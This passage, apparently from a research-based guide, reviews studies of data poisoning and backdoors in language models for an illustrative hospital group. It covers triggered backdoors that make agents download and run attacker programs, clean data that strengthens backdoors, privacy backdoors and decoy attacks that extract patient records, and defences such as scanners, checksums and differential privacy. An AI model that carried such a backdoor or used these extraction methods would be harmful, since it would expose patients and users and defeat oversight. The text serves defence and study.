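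They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had spread the poisoned data through the earlier training. They compared only three ways of spreading it, too few to determine what makes a backdoor last.

In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, and they did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poisoned data.

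These results don't make 250 a universal threshold. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that the team chose gibberish because they could measure it in a base model without fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, was harder to plant. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. None of the models pretrained from random weights was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the hospital's illustrative base model was trained on nearly 300. Souly and colleagues also didn't check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

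### Whether backdoors survive later training

Two papers from 2026 tested this kind of persistence and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In the first, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. At each stage they checked which of two sentences, identical except for the company's name, the model considered more probable. These are the increases, in percentage points, in how often it favoured the attacker's choice, when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens:

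| Model | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 260 million parameters | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million parameters | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models therefore lost more of the bias, even though they had been trained on more poison. At lower poison rates the trend was similar, but the largest model kept about a fifth of the effect. The test used only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, so an increase of one or two points could be noise.

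The second paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program controlled by the attacker. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with poison again making up 0.1%. The later training, all of it clean, used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

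One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's own request. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once.

| Model | Success with the ordinary file path | Success with the rare string |
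|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% success rate makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a prompt counts as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, the command would need to appear in only about 8% of single attempts to produce that rate. The measure is still reasonable for this threat, because a widely used agent makes many attempts and the attacker needs only one to work.

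The later training didn't remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate with the file path was 92.0% after the worked examples, 91.3% after the paired answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before any of this training, the rate was low at every model size. Hu and colleagues think this was because the base models hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. So anyone who tested only the base model could have missed the attack. Benchmark scores didn't reveal it either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

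The two studies can both be right because they differed in what they planted, how they planted it and how they measured it. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger, and later training on ordinary conversations can directly change how a model answers ordinary questions. Clean examples that never include the trigger may leave a triggered behaviour almost untouched. Graf and colleagues also repeated 40 short passages for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues used a large and varied set of documents, many of which stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. Documents that imitated an agent's conversation worked much less well, with a success rate of 3.2% for the file path in the largest model. Graf and colleagues measured small shifts in probability, while Hu and colleagues looked for one success in 32 attempts. Nobody has tested both kinds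 of poison in the same models, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

The agent experiments also complicate the claim that 250 documents are enough. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on just 1.4% of prompts, against 20% for a matching model trained on 200 times as much poison. This was a single training run, so the exact figure isn't reliable. But 500,000 tokens is slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make a model of any size write gibberish, so a complex behaviour that has to survive later training evidently takes more poison.

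The hospital group can't assume that training on its notes would remove hidden behaviour from a poisoned base model. Millions of clinical notes might overwrite a bias about a drug if they mention that drug often, but they would probably have much less effect on a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

### Poison in the private data

Some of the hospital's notes come from people outside the group, and any of them could plant poison more directly than a stranger on the web, because they don't have to wait for a crawler to collect it and the notes may not go through a quality filter. In the illustrative archive, 420,000 tokens is about 1,050 notes of average length, or 0.02% of the total. A busy transcription contractor might type that many in a month. That might not be enough to plant a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues didn't test clinical text or the omission of a particular warning.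 But a check of a few hundred randomly chosen notes would probably miss all the poisoned ones.

The smaller fine-tuning set is more exposed to poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat an arbitrary phrase as negative. If the hospital group hired contractors to write 10,000 discharge summaries, a single contractor could easily supply 100 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, but say researchers have studied this risk less than poisoning through the web.

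Poisoned examples don't have to look wrong. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which a human checker would consider every altered example correct. For instance, a contractor could write accurate summaries that mention allergies except when the notes include a certain brand name. A reviewer who read one of these summaries might see an ordinary oversight. (An attacker can also poison a model so that it later reveals private data.)

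### Why clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

A common defence is to add more clean data to dilute the poisoned examples. The NSA guidance recommends this if the poisoned examples are few. However, Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make the backdoor stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the answers that were plain lists of numbers, containing no German, and used them to train adapters on a fresh copy of the same model. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was Michael.

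They then added clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 clean lists in the mixture, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Longer training doesn't explain this. When they trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, the model produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

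Lists of numbers can teach a model to answer in German. Earlier research found that traits can pass through unrelated text when the model that writes it and the model that learns from it start from the same weights, but the strengthening effect doesn't depend on shared starting weights. Clarke and colleagues also trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the answer was one of 208 outdated bird names. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in about 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names for other users raised the figure to 72%. A small image classifier showed the same pattern.

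Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can't determine which of them should be linked to the hidden behaviour. It tends to link the behaviour to the task, because that takes a smaller change to the model. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't produce the behaviour, which leaves only the trigger. The share of the behaviour that appears when a user's message contains the trigger is

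$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 for clean examples that are unrelated to the poison to 1 for examples of exactly the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples give:

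| Clean examples | Similarity to the poisoned task, $q$ | Share of the behaviour, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

Because the constants are illustrative, only the general pattern in this table is meaningful. It agrees with the experiments in one important way, in that similarity matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model answered Michael in German 0% of the time. When they replaced only half of the lists in one mixture, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the replacement answers came from. Unrelated text weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it while some similar clean examples remained.

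This is a problem for anyone with a private archive, because its clean notes closely resemble any poisoned ones. The same departments wrote them, using the same templates and abbreviations. If a contractor's notes all contained a trigger that the other notes lacked, the rest of the archive could supply the contrast that makes the backdoor work. The NSA guidance suggests creating extra clean data by slightly varying existing examples, which would produce the kind of data that Clarke and colleagues found most likely to strengthen a backdoor. General web text is less similar and might weaken one, but only if it is clean.

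The finding also affects how the group should test a contractor's work. If it trains a small model on one contractor's notes alone and looks for odd behaviour, it might find nothing, even if the same notes would plant a backdoor once they joined the archive. A trial on the full mixture would be more informative, although the testers still wouldn't know which trigger to try.

Clarke and colleagues tested artificial poison on two language models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, so nobody knows how common the effect is in practice. The effect also requires a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. When poison was so rare that most batches contained none, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Most of the experiments used LoRA adapters, which the hospital group might well choose. When they fine-tuned all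 the weights of the smaller model, the backdoor appeared but usually vanished later in training. More clean data may therefore strengthen a backdoor, weaken it or do nothing, and a data owner who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't predict which.

### Source records and signed datasets

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. This mostly helps defenders who hold the data. The hospital group can inspect its own notes but not the base model's training text.

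The NSA guidance recommends recording the source of every piece of data in a ledger that people can add to but not alter. The owner should sign the original data cryptographically, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. The software should check the signatures before every training run and stop if they don't match. Hashes let the owner detect files that have changed in storage or during a download.

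These measures would catch an intruder who edits stored notes, but not a contractor who submits poisoned notes under their own name. A valid signature shows only who supplied the text and that nobody has altered it since. If the hospital group later learned that one contractor was malicious, it could use the records to find all of that contractor's notes, return to the weights from before it used them, and train again without them. It could also limit how many examples any one outside source contributes. The results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this limit should be a number rather than a percentage.

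Source records are much harder to keep for the web, where a page can change completely without notice. The NSA guidance suggests trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. That would stop someone who controls one site, but the commenting attack that Graf and colleagues studied puts the same message on thousands of sites. For base models, the guidance says developers should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer who never looked for poison could honestly certify this. The guidance also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid using it for now, which would rule out most of the base models the hospital group could choose.

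### Filtering

Filters that look for statistical oddities would probably catch documents full of gibberish, but they are less likely to catch the documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues, which read like ordinary technical writing. The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor".

A filter has to be very thorough when a few hundred documents are enough to plant hidden behaviour. If an attacker got 2,500 poisoned pages into a crawl and a filter removed 90% of them, 250 would remain. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record but gives little protection against hundreds of poisoned ones.

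Graf and colleagues suggest filtering by where text appears on a page. Developers could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages that let anyone post anonymously, or compare successive copies of a page to find recent additions. Graf and colleagues also tested having another model paraphrase web text before training. Paraphrasing removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

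### Searching a model for backdoors

An owner who receives only the weights can search them for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a tool for this. The tool depends on memorisation, the same property that lets attackers extract patients' phone numbers, because a model that has learned a backdoor may also have memorised some of the poisoned text. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner has the model reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, and scores each one by whether it produces the unusual internal activity and output that backdoor triggers tend to cause. It then gives the user a ranked list of possible triggers, without the user needing to know what the backdoor does.

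The scanner needs access to the weights, so the hospital group could use it on a downloaded model but not on one it can only query through a vendor's service. The trade publication AI News reports that the tool can't repair a model, so a group that finds a backdoor would usually have to discard the model and choose another.

Microsoft's method is weaker against triggers that are concepts rather than strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world (Harry Potter). The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text, an ordinary question about a book title, would not have activated it. The researchers tested only the first step of Microsoft's method and were presenting a rival one.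 Still, the result isn't surprising, because a concept has no fixed wording for the model to memorise.

People looking for a backdoor may not always need its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off several backdoors. Souly and colleagues, however, found that similar phrases rarely activated theirs. A trigger's precision probably depends on how the attacker trained the model. An attacker can make the trigger more precise by including training examples where similar phrases don't produce the hidden behaviour.

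Researchers can also look for a backdoor in the model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that switched models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from English to French or German. Internal signals distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing some signals stopped the switch, but others that reliably detected the trigger did not control the behaviour. The researchers already knew the triggers, which the hospital group wouldn't, so the method is more useful for understanding a backdoor than for finding one.

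### Limiting what the model can do

Because no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. The agent can run in an isolated environment with few permissions, and a person can approve risky commands. These checks work regardless of the trigger because the attack has to end in an action that someone can block.

The hospital group could apply this by letting its model draft text but not run commands, send messages or change prescriptions. That would prevent the attack that Hu and colleagues demonstrated, but not a backdoor that leaves an allergy out of a discharge summary, because the harm is in the text itself. To catch that omission, the group would need a doctor to compare each draft with the record, or separate software to check that every recorded allergy appears in the draft.

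## Poisoning that makes a model leak private data

Someone who alters a base model's weights before the illustrative hospital group downloads them can make the notes the group later trains it on easier to detect or recover. Researchers call this alteration a privacy backdoor. It can expose patients even if the model drafts every discharge summary correctly and the group guards its archive perfectly, because the attacker doesn't need access to the archive. Someone who contributes to the private data can also poison it to expose other people's contributions.

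### From an altered base model to a leaked record

The attacker starts with a genuine base model, changes its weights and publishes the result. The hospital group downloads the altered model and trains it on its notes in the usual way. Once the finished model is in use, the attacker queries it and looks for traces of particular records. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, a sharing site that hosted more than 500,000 models at the time. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user might get the wrong model by mistyping a name, installing a package that poses as a newer version of the real one, or downloading from a hacked repository.

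In the attack that Wen and colleagues describe, the attacker has a list of texts and wants to know which ones are in a group's private data. Before publishing a model, the attacker trains it on all of them until it has memorised them, and also on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. When the group then trains the model on its private data, this reinforces the listed texts that are in the data, while the model gradually forgets the rest. Every text on the list starts with a very low loss, so a higher loss after the group's training suggests that the text wasn't in the private data.

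To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues planted invented personal details in fine-tuning data. They used GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, for general text, and ClinicalBERT, a small medical model, for real hospital notes. The table shows how many planted details the attack identified when it flagged only 1% of the texts that weren't in the data.

| Planted details | Untampered base model | Tampered base model |
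|---|---|---|
| Simple personal details | 24% | 96% |
| More varied personal details | 5% | 87% |
| Patients with rare diagnoses, in hospital notes | 2% | 93% |

In the hospital test, the tampered model's loss on held-out text before fine-tuning was 1.42, compared with 5.01 for the untampered model, so a group choosing its base model by loss would have picked the tampered one. The gap also means that some of the increase in leakage may come from extra training on similar text. That can't explain the middle row, where both models started with the same loss.

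The attack can only confirm what the attacker already suspects about a patient, but the tampering also exposes other records. Wen and colleagues' tampered model leaked 66% of similar planted details that were not on the attacker's list, compared with 5% for an untampered model.

The attack in *PreCurious* needs only text of the same kind as the private data, such as notes from a different hospital, rather than a list. If the attacker first teaches the model the shared patterns of clinical notes, the group's training starts closer to the stage where the model memorises single records. This works when the group trains for a fixed number of passes. If the group instead stops at a set level of performance, the attacker can make the model worse at clinical text, so that it needs more passes over the notes to reach that level. The attacker can also publish plausible training instructions with the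 model to steer the group towards one stopping rule or the other.

Liu and colleagues tried this with LoRA adapters on GPT-2. With false alarms again at 1% of outside texts, tampering increased the share of training texts the attack identified from 3% to 17% for Enron emails, from 27% to 53% for medical papers and from 37% to 98% for financial text. Nearly all the benefit goes to the person who tampered with the model and can use the altered version for comparison. After lighter tampering, an attacker who could see only the finished model's loss on the emails had an AUC of about 0.55, the same as with an untampered model.

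### Weights that capture whole records

These methods strengthen the traces that training already leaves. In a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built models that store entire training examples in their weights.

Their method relies on how training adjusts a single unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies its input $x$ by a set of weights $w$, adds a number $b$, and passes on the result only if it is positive. If it is, one training step on that input changes the unit by

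$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. Dividing the first change by the second gives $x$, which is the training example itself. Ordinarily, thousands of later steps would blur it. Feng and Tramèr set the starting weights so that each of these units responds to very few inputs, and so that its first adjustment usually switches it off for the rest of training. The example then stays in the weights until somebody reads it.

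Researchers fine-tuned a tampered-with copy of BERT, a small language model from Google, to classify questions. From the fine-tuned weights, they recovered some of the training questions almost word for word, including one about how the date of Easter is determined. Across their text and image models, they recovered dozens of training examples.

The attack has limits that matter to the hospital group. It needs the finished weights, although Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture from a small image network without them, using fewer than 10,000 queries. They tested text classifiers, not models that write text, and trained all the weights rather than an adapter. The tampering also reduced accuracy, and they report only runs in which the model still worked. If the group kept its weights on its own servers, an outsider would have to break in to use this method, but publishing the weights would also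 release any notes captured in them.

### Decoys around an unknown secret

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model memorise a record that the attacker knows exists but hasn't seen. Suppose the private data includes Alice's social security number. The attacker adds decoys, which are copies of the sentence with random numbers in place of hers, and arranges for training to make those numbers less probable. Training on the genuine record still makes the real number more probable. Learning what such numbers generally look like would lower the loss on the real record but raise it on the decoys, so the model memorises the real number as an exception.

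An attacker who controls the training software can reverse the adjustment for the decoys. An attacker who can only contribute data can get a similar effect by putting specially chosen text in front of each decoy, but has to work out that text on a model with the same architecture as the victim's. Al Mamun and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging changes to the weights instead of their data. One of the ten participants in that test was dishonest.

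They targeted 100 secrets at once, mostly with 100 decoys for each. The table gives the share of secrets to which the finished model assigned a probability above 50%. At that probability, an attacker has at least a 75% chance of seeing the secret within two attempts.

| Model | Training method | No poisoning | Poisoned data only | Altered training software | One dishonest participant in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
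| DistilGPT-2, 82 million parameters | All weights | 0% | 54% | 99% | 85% |
| Pythia, 160 million | All weights | 0% | 64% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | All weights | 1% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | LoRA adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | LoRA adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | LoRA adapter | 0% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Among the models with all their weights trained, poisoned data worked better on the larger ones. The adapters gave no visible protection, which is surprising because LoRA cut the share of details identified from 87% to 33% in Wen and colleagues' experiments. It isn't clear why the results differ. Every Llama model used an adapter and none of the smaller models did. The two groups also learned from different texts, so the table can't separate the effects of size, data and training method. All the data-only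 and altered-software runs made 20 passes over the data. The hospital group's continued pretraining would make 2.5 passes at a 25% private share, and nobody knows how well the decoys would work in that setting.

The attacker also has to get the number of decoys about right. In a test on one social security number, the real number had a probability of only 0.09 with 50 decoys and 0.44 with 100, but the attack got weaker again with 500 or 1,000. The decoys might also be easy to find, since anyone who compares a hundred notes about the same patient ought to notice that they give a hundred different phone numbers. Al Mamun and colleagues didn't test such a check, but they did test four defences for federated learning on one small model. Only one, AlignIns, removed the dishonest participant without also rejecting honest ones.

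### Extraction through a shared fine-tuning set

The decoy attack needs a particular target, but Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider a contributor who wants as much of everyone else's data as possible. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes an untampered base model on questions and answers from many users, then offers a service that returns only text, not probabilities.

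The attacker contributes some ordinary questions and answers, along with examples in which a user requests a question on some topic and the reply is one of those same questions. These examples train the model to recite questions on request, and it then also recites questions that other people contributed. After the model's release, the attacker requests questions on about 400 topics in mathematics and programming. The attacker samples more often from topics where a second model predicts the replies poorly, because those replies are less likely to be generic.

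Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 genuine ones and trained the model for three passes over the data. They counted a question as extracted if the model's output matched it almost word for word. The table covers their two datasets, OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) and AceReason (mathematics and programming).

| Model | OpenMathInstruct, clean | OpenMathInstruct, poisoned | AceReason, clean | AceReason, poisoned |
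|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31% | 2.77% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.85% | 4.47% | 1.21% | 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.38% | 8.44% | 1.84% | 2.59% |

The poison increased the number of questions the attacker extracted from about 120 to about 425 in the best case for the attacker, but made almost no difference in the worst. The table gives no way to predict which models will be vulnerable. The attacker collected roughly 40,000 replies from each model. Collecting more raised the extraction rate for Qwen2.5 7B on OpenMathInstruct to 19%.

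Furukawa and Oprea also tested a weaker attacker, who can only chat with the company's existing model and hope that the company keeps the conversations for training. On OpenMathInstruct, this attacker extracted 3.49% of the questions from Qwen2.5 14B, still more than without poisoning. They also compared their dishonest contributor with a rival attack, in which the publisher of the base model plants the backdoor. The contributor extracted more than the publisher in all eight cases, and in four of them the publisher's attack leaked less than clean training did. Furukawa and Oprea implemented the rival method themselves, so these results may understate how well it works.

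These rates come from models trained with the loss computed on both the users' questions and the answers. When Furukawa and Oprea computed the loss only on the answers, which is more common, fewer questions leaked, but poisoning still increased the leakage in most cases.

Filtering the contributions helped less. The best filter tested caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. A language model used to judge each example caught 4%. The poisoned examples are hard to detect because they are ordinary, sensible questions.

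The hospital group would face this risk if contractors wrote its 10,000 worked examples and some of those contractors could also use the finished model. A contractor might then recover parts of ward notes that other contractors had worked on. Computing the loss only on the discharge summaries would partly protect the notes, but not the summaries, which contain much of the same information. Furukawa and Oprea tested school-style problems, so the rates for clinical text could be quite different.

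### Extraction at an epsilon of 0.05

Liu and colleagues also report extracting specific email addresses from a model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 0.05, which is a very strict limit. Their attacker had a scrubbed copy of the victim's data, the Enron emails with addresses and phone numbers masked, and trained the base model on it. The victim then fine-tuned that model on the original emails. Hospitals and researchers release scrubbed datasets, so an attacker could plausibly get such a copy.

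If training had really leaked those addresses, the result would contradict a mathematical proof. At an epsilon of 0.05, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, apart from a tiny allowance called delta. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding an address when the record is absent would have at most about a 10.5% chance when it is present. A malicious base model doesn't weaken this limit, because the proof doesn't assume that the starting weights are free of tampering.

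The experiment doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee. Epsilon covers only the victim's training run, and the scrubbed copy is a separate release of the same emails, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the attacker learns from that copy. Scrubbed emails may still contain the writers' names, and many addresses can be guessed from a name. To find out how much of the result came from training, Liu and colleagues would have needed to repeat the run with the same tampered model but without the secret addresses, and they report no such run. They compared the tampered model with an untampered one, which shows that the starting model matters but not that the private records leaked.

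The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If an address appeared in 50 separate emails, their combined limit would be an epsilon of 2.5, which allows a factor of about 12.

The evidence for extraction is thin. It consists of three email addresses, and Liu and colleagues estimated their ranks from a fitted curve because there are about $10^{14}$ strings of ten letters, too many to rank in full. They counted an address as extracted when its estimated exposure was above 47, the highest value that a true ranking could produce.

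Their membership test results fit the guarantee better. With an adapter on financial text, the attack on the tampered model had an AUC of 0.998 without differential privacy and 0.548 at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 0.05 the AUC was 0.535, which is above the limit of about 0.51 that this epsilon permits. The untampered model also exceeded that limit, at 0.520. Chance alone could account for the difference, because the percentages in the results imply a test on only about 350 training texts.

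*Loss Landscape Poisoning* similarly claims that an attacker can get past differential privacy by comparing the loss on a candidate secret with the loss on slightly altered versions of it. In a test of one secret number in one small model, the true number ranked first only when the noise was so low that epsilon was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 10, the true number was among the top 100 candidates, but its score was below the average for the decoys.

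Feng and Tramèr found a more serious problem for anyone who relies on differential privacy. Attacks on ordinary models usually extract much less than the proven limit, so developers often accept a loose limit, such as an epsilon of 8, and expect the real leakage to be far lower. On a tampered image classifier, the measured leakage came close to the proven limit but didn't exceed it. An epsilon of 8 allows one person's record to make a given result nearly 3,000 times as likely. The hospital group could perhaps accept that limit if it trusted its base model, but if the model came from an unknown source, it should assume that an attacker can reach the limit.

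### Checks on a downloaded base model

The simplest protection is to download the model from its developer. An attacker who alters somebody else's model must get the group to choose the altered copy, and many ways of doing that depend on carelessness. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums (hashes of the model files) and that users insist on them. If the checksums match, the group has the file the developer released. The group should get the checksum from the developer's own site, because someone who uploads a doctored model can also publish a checksum that matches it.

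A checksum proves where a model came from, but a dishonest developer can publish a correct checksum for a tampered model, and an honest one might unknowingly release a compromised model. Furukawa and Oprea cite research from 2024 in which poisoned pretraining data increased the leakage of personal details used in later fine-tuning. In principle, a stranger could weaken the privacy of the hospital's notes by poisoning web text used to train the base model, without ever touching the weights. Safer file formats can stop a downloaded file from running malicious code, but they don't stop a privacy backdoor, because it consists of ordinary numbers in the model's weights.

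The group could compare the downloaded model with a clean copy of the same model, if it had one. Liu and colleagues tried this before fine-tuning and found only small differences. The clean model could complete 3.6% of the Enron passages they tested, and the tampered one 4.9%. Restoring part of the original weights made the tampering harder to spot in some tests but also made the attack unreliable. On medical papers with one type of adapter, the disguised model had an AUC of 0.61, lower than the 0.75 for a clean model. The comparison also has a weakness, because a group with a clean copy could just use that copy.

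A comparison after fine-tuning would probably be more informative. The group could plant the same invented patients in a sample of its notes, train two candidate base models on the sample, and see which one leaks more. Tampering in Wen and colleagues' tests also exposed details that the attacker hadn't targeted, so the planted records might reveal it even if the group can't guess what the attacker targeted. A difference in leakage wouldn't prove tampering, because untampered models also differ a lot, as Noor and colleagues found with two generations of Gemma. But the group can reject a model that leaks more without knowing why it does. It should choose its own training settings for both this test and the real run, since the model publisher's instructions may be part of the attack.

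Restricting access to the finished model limits what an attacker can do with a backdoor that the group has missed. Wen and colleagues' attack fell from 87% to 45% when the service returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. Returning text alone would block the attacks that depend on reading the loss directly, but not the attack on shared fine-tuning sets. If only hospital staff can query the model, the person who uploaded the base model needs an accomplice or a stolen login, but a contractor with an account already has access. A cap on the number of queries would hinder both attackers. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker needed about 40,000 replies, which would take a clinician asking 50 questions every working day more than three years to collect.

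## Differential privacy as a limit on leakage

Removing duplicates, scrubbing names and capping queries protect against known attacks. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about one record, by any method, even if they can read the weights. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. Developers achieve it by adding random noise during training, which reduces accuracy and increases computing time.

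### What epsilon and delta permit

Take two archives, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one record, which only one of them contains. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A result here is the whole finished model. The same limit covers anything someone later computes from the model, such as an answer to a prompt, so an attacker can't get past the limit with a cleverer prompt.

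At an epsilon of 1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. If the model would give a certain answer 1% of the time without a patient's note, it can give that answer at most 2.7% of the time with the note, leaving delta aside. The same factor caps how far the model can shift the odds that a record was in the training data:

| Epsilon | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 1% | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 50% |
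|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, but at an epsilon of 8, which is common in research, the proof alone rules out very little.

Delta allows rare failures of the limit. A method that published each note in full with probability $10^{-5}$, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of $10^{-5}$. In the illustrative hospital archive of 5 million notes, it would publish about 50. Delta should therefore be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

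The guarantee limits the influence of a person's own records, so it doesn't cover what other people's records reveal about that person. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that many illnesses are contagious or hereditary. The model could learn about a son's genetic condition from a mention in his mother's notes, even if the archive had none of his own.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

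The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. It works with gradients. A record's gradient has one number for each weight, which measures how much the loss on that record would change if the weight rose slightly. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of records at random.
2. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of each record separately.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$ to that length.
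4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise $z$ to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size $B$.
5. It uses the noisy average to adjust the weights $\theta$.
6. An accounting program updates the epsilon spent so far, and training must stop once it reaches the agreed limit.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I),$$

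where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise. If $C$ is 1 and a note's gradient has a length of 5, the software divides that gradient by 5. Clipping ensures that no note can move the total by more than $C$, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to detect.

The model predicts unusual notes badly, so they tend to produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. This helps prevent the model from memorising a phone number, but also makes it harder for the model to learn from the few patients with a rare disease.

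Choosing batches at random reduces the epsilon that each step adds, since an attacker can't know which steps used a particular note. Trial runs also count towards the total epsilon. If the hospital group trained ten models with different settings and released the best, all ten runs would have used the notes.

Computing a separate gradient for every record is slow. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simple implementation loses much of the speed of modern chips, which are built to process many examples together. Engineers can work around this, but doing so takes expertise that a hospital may not have.

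### Notes, patients and contributors

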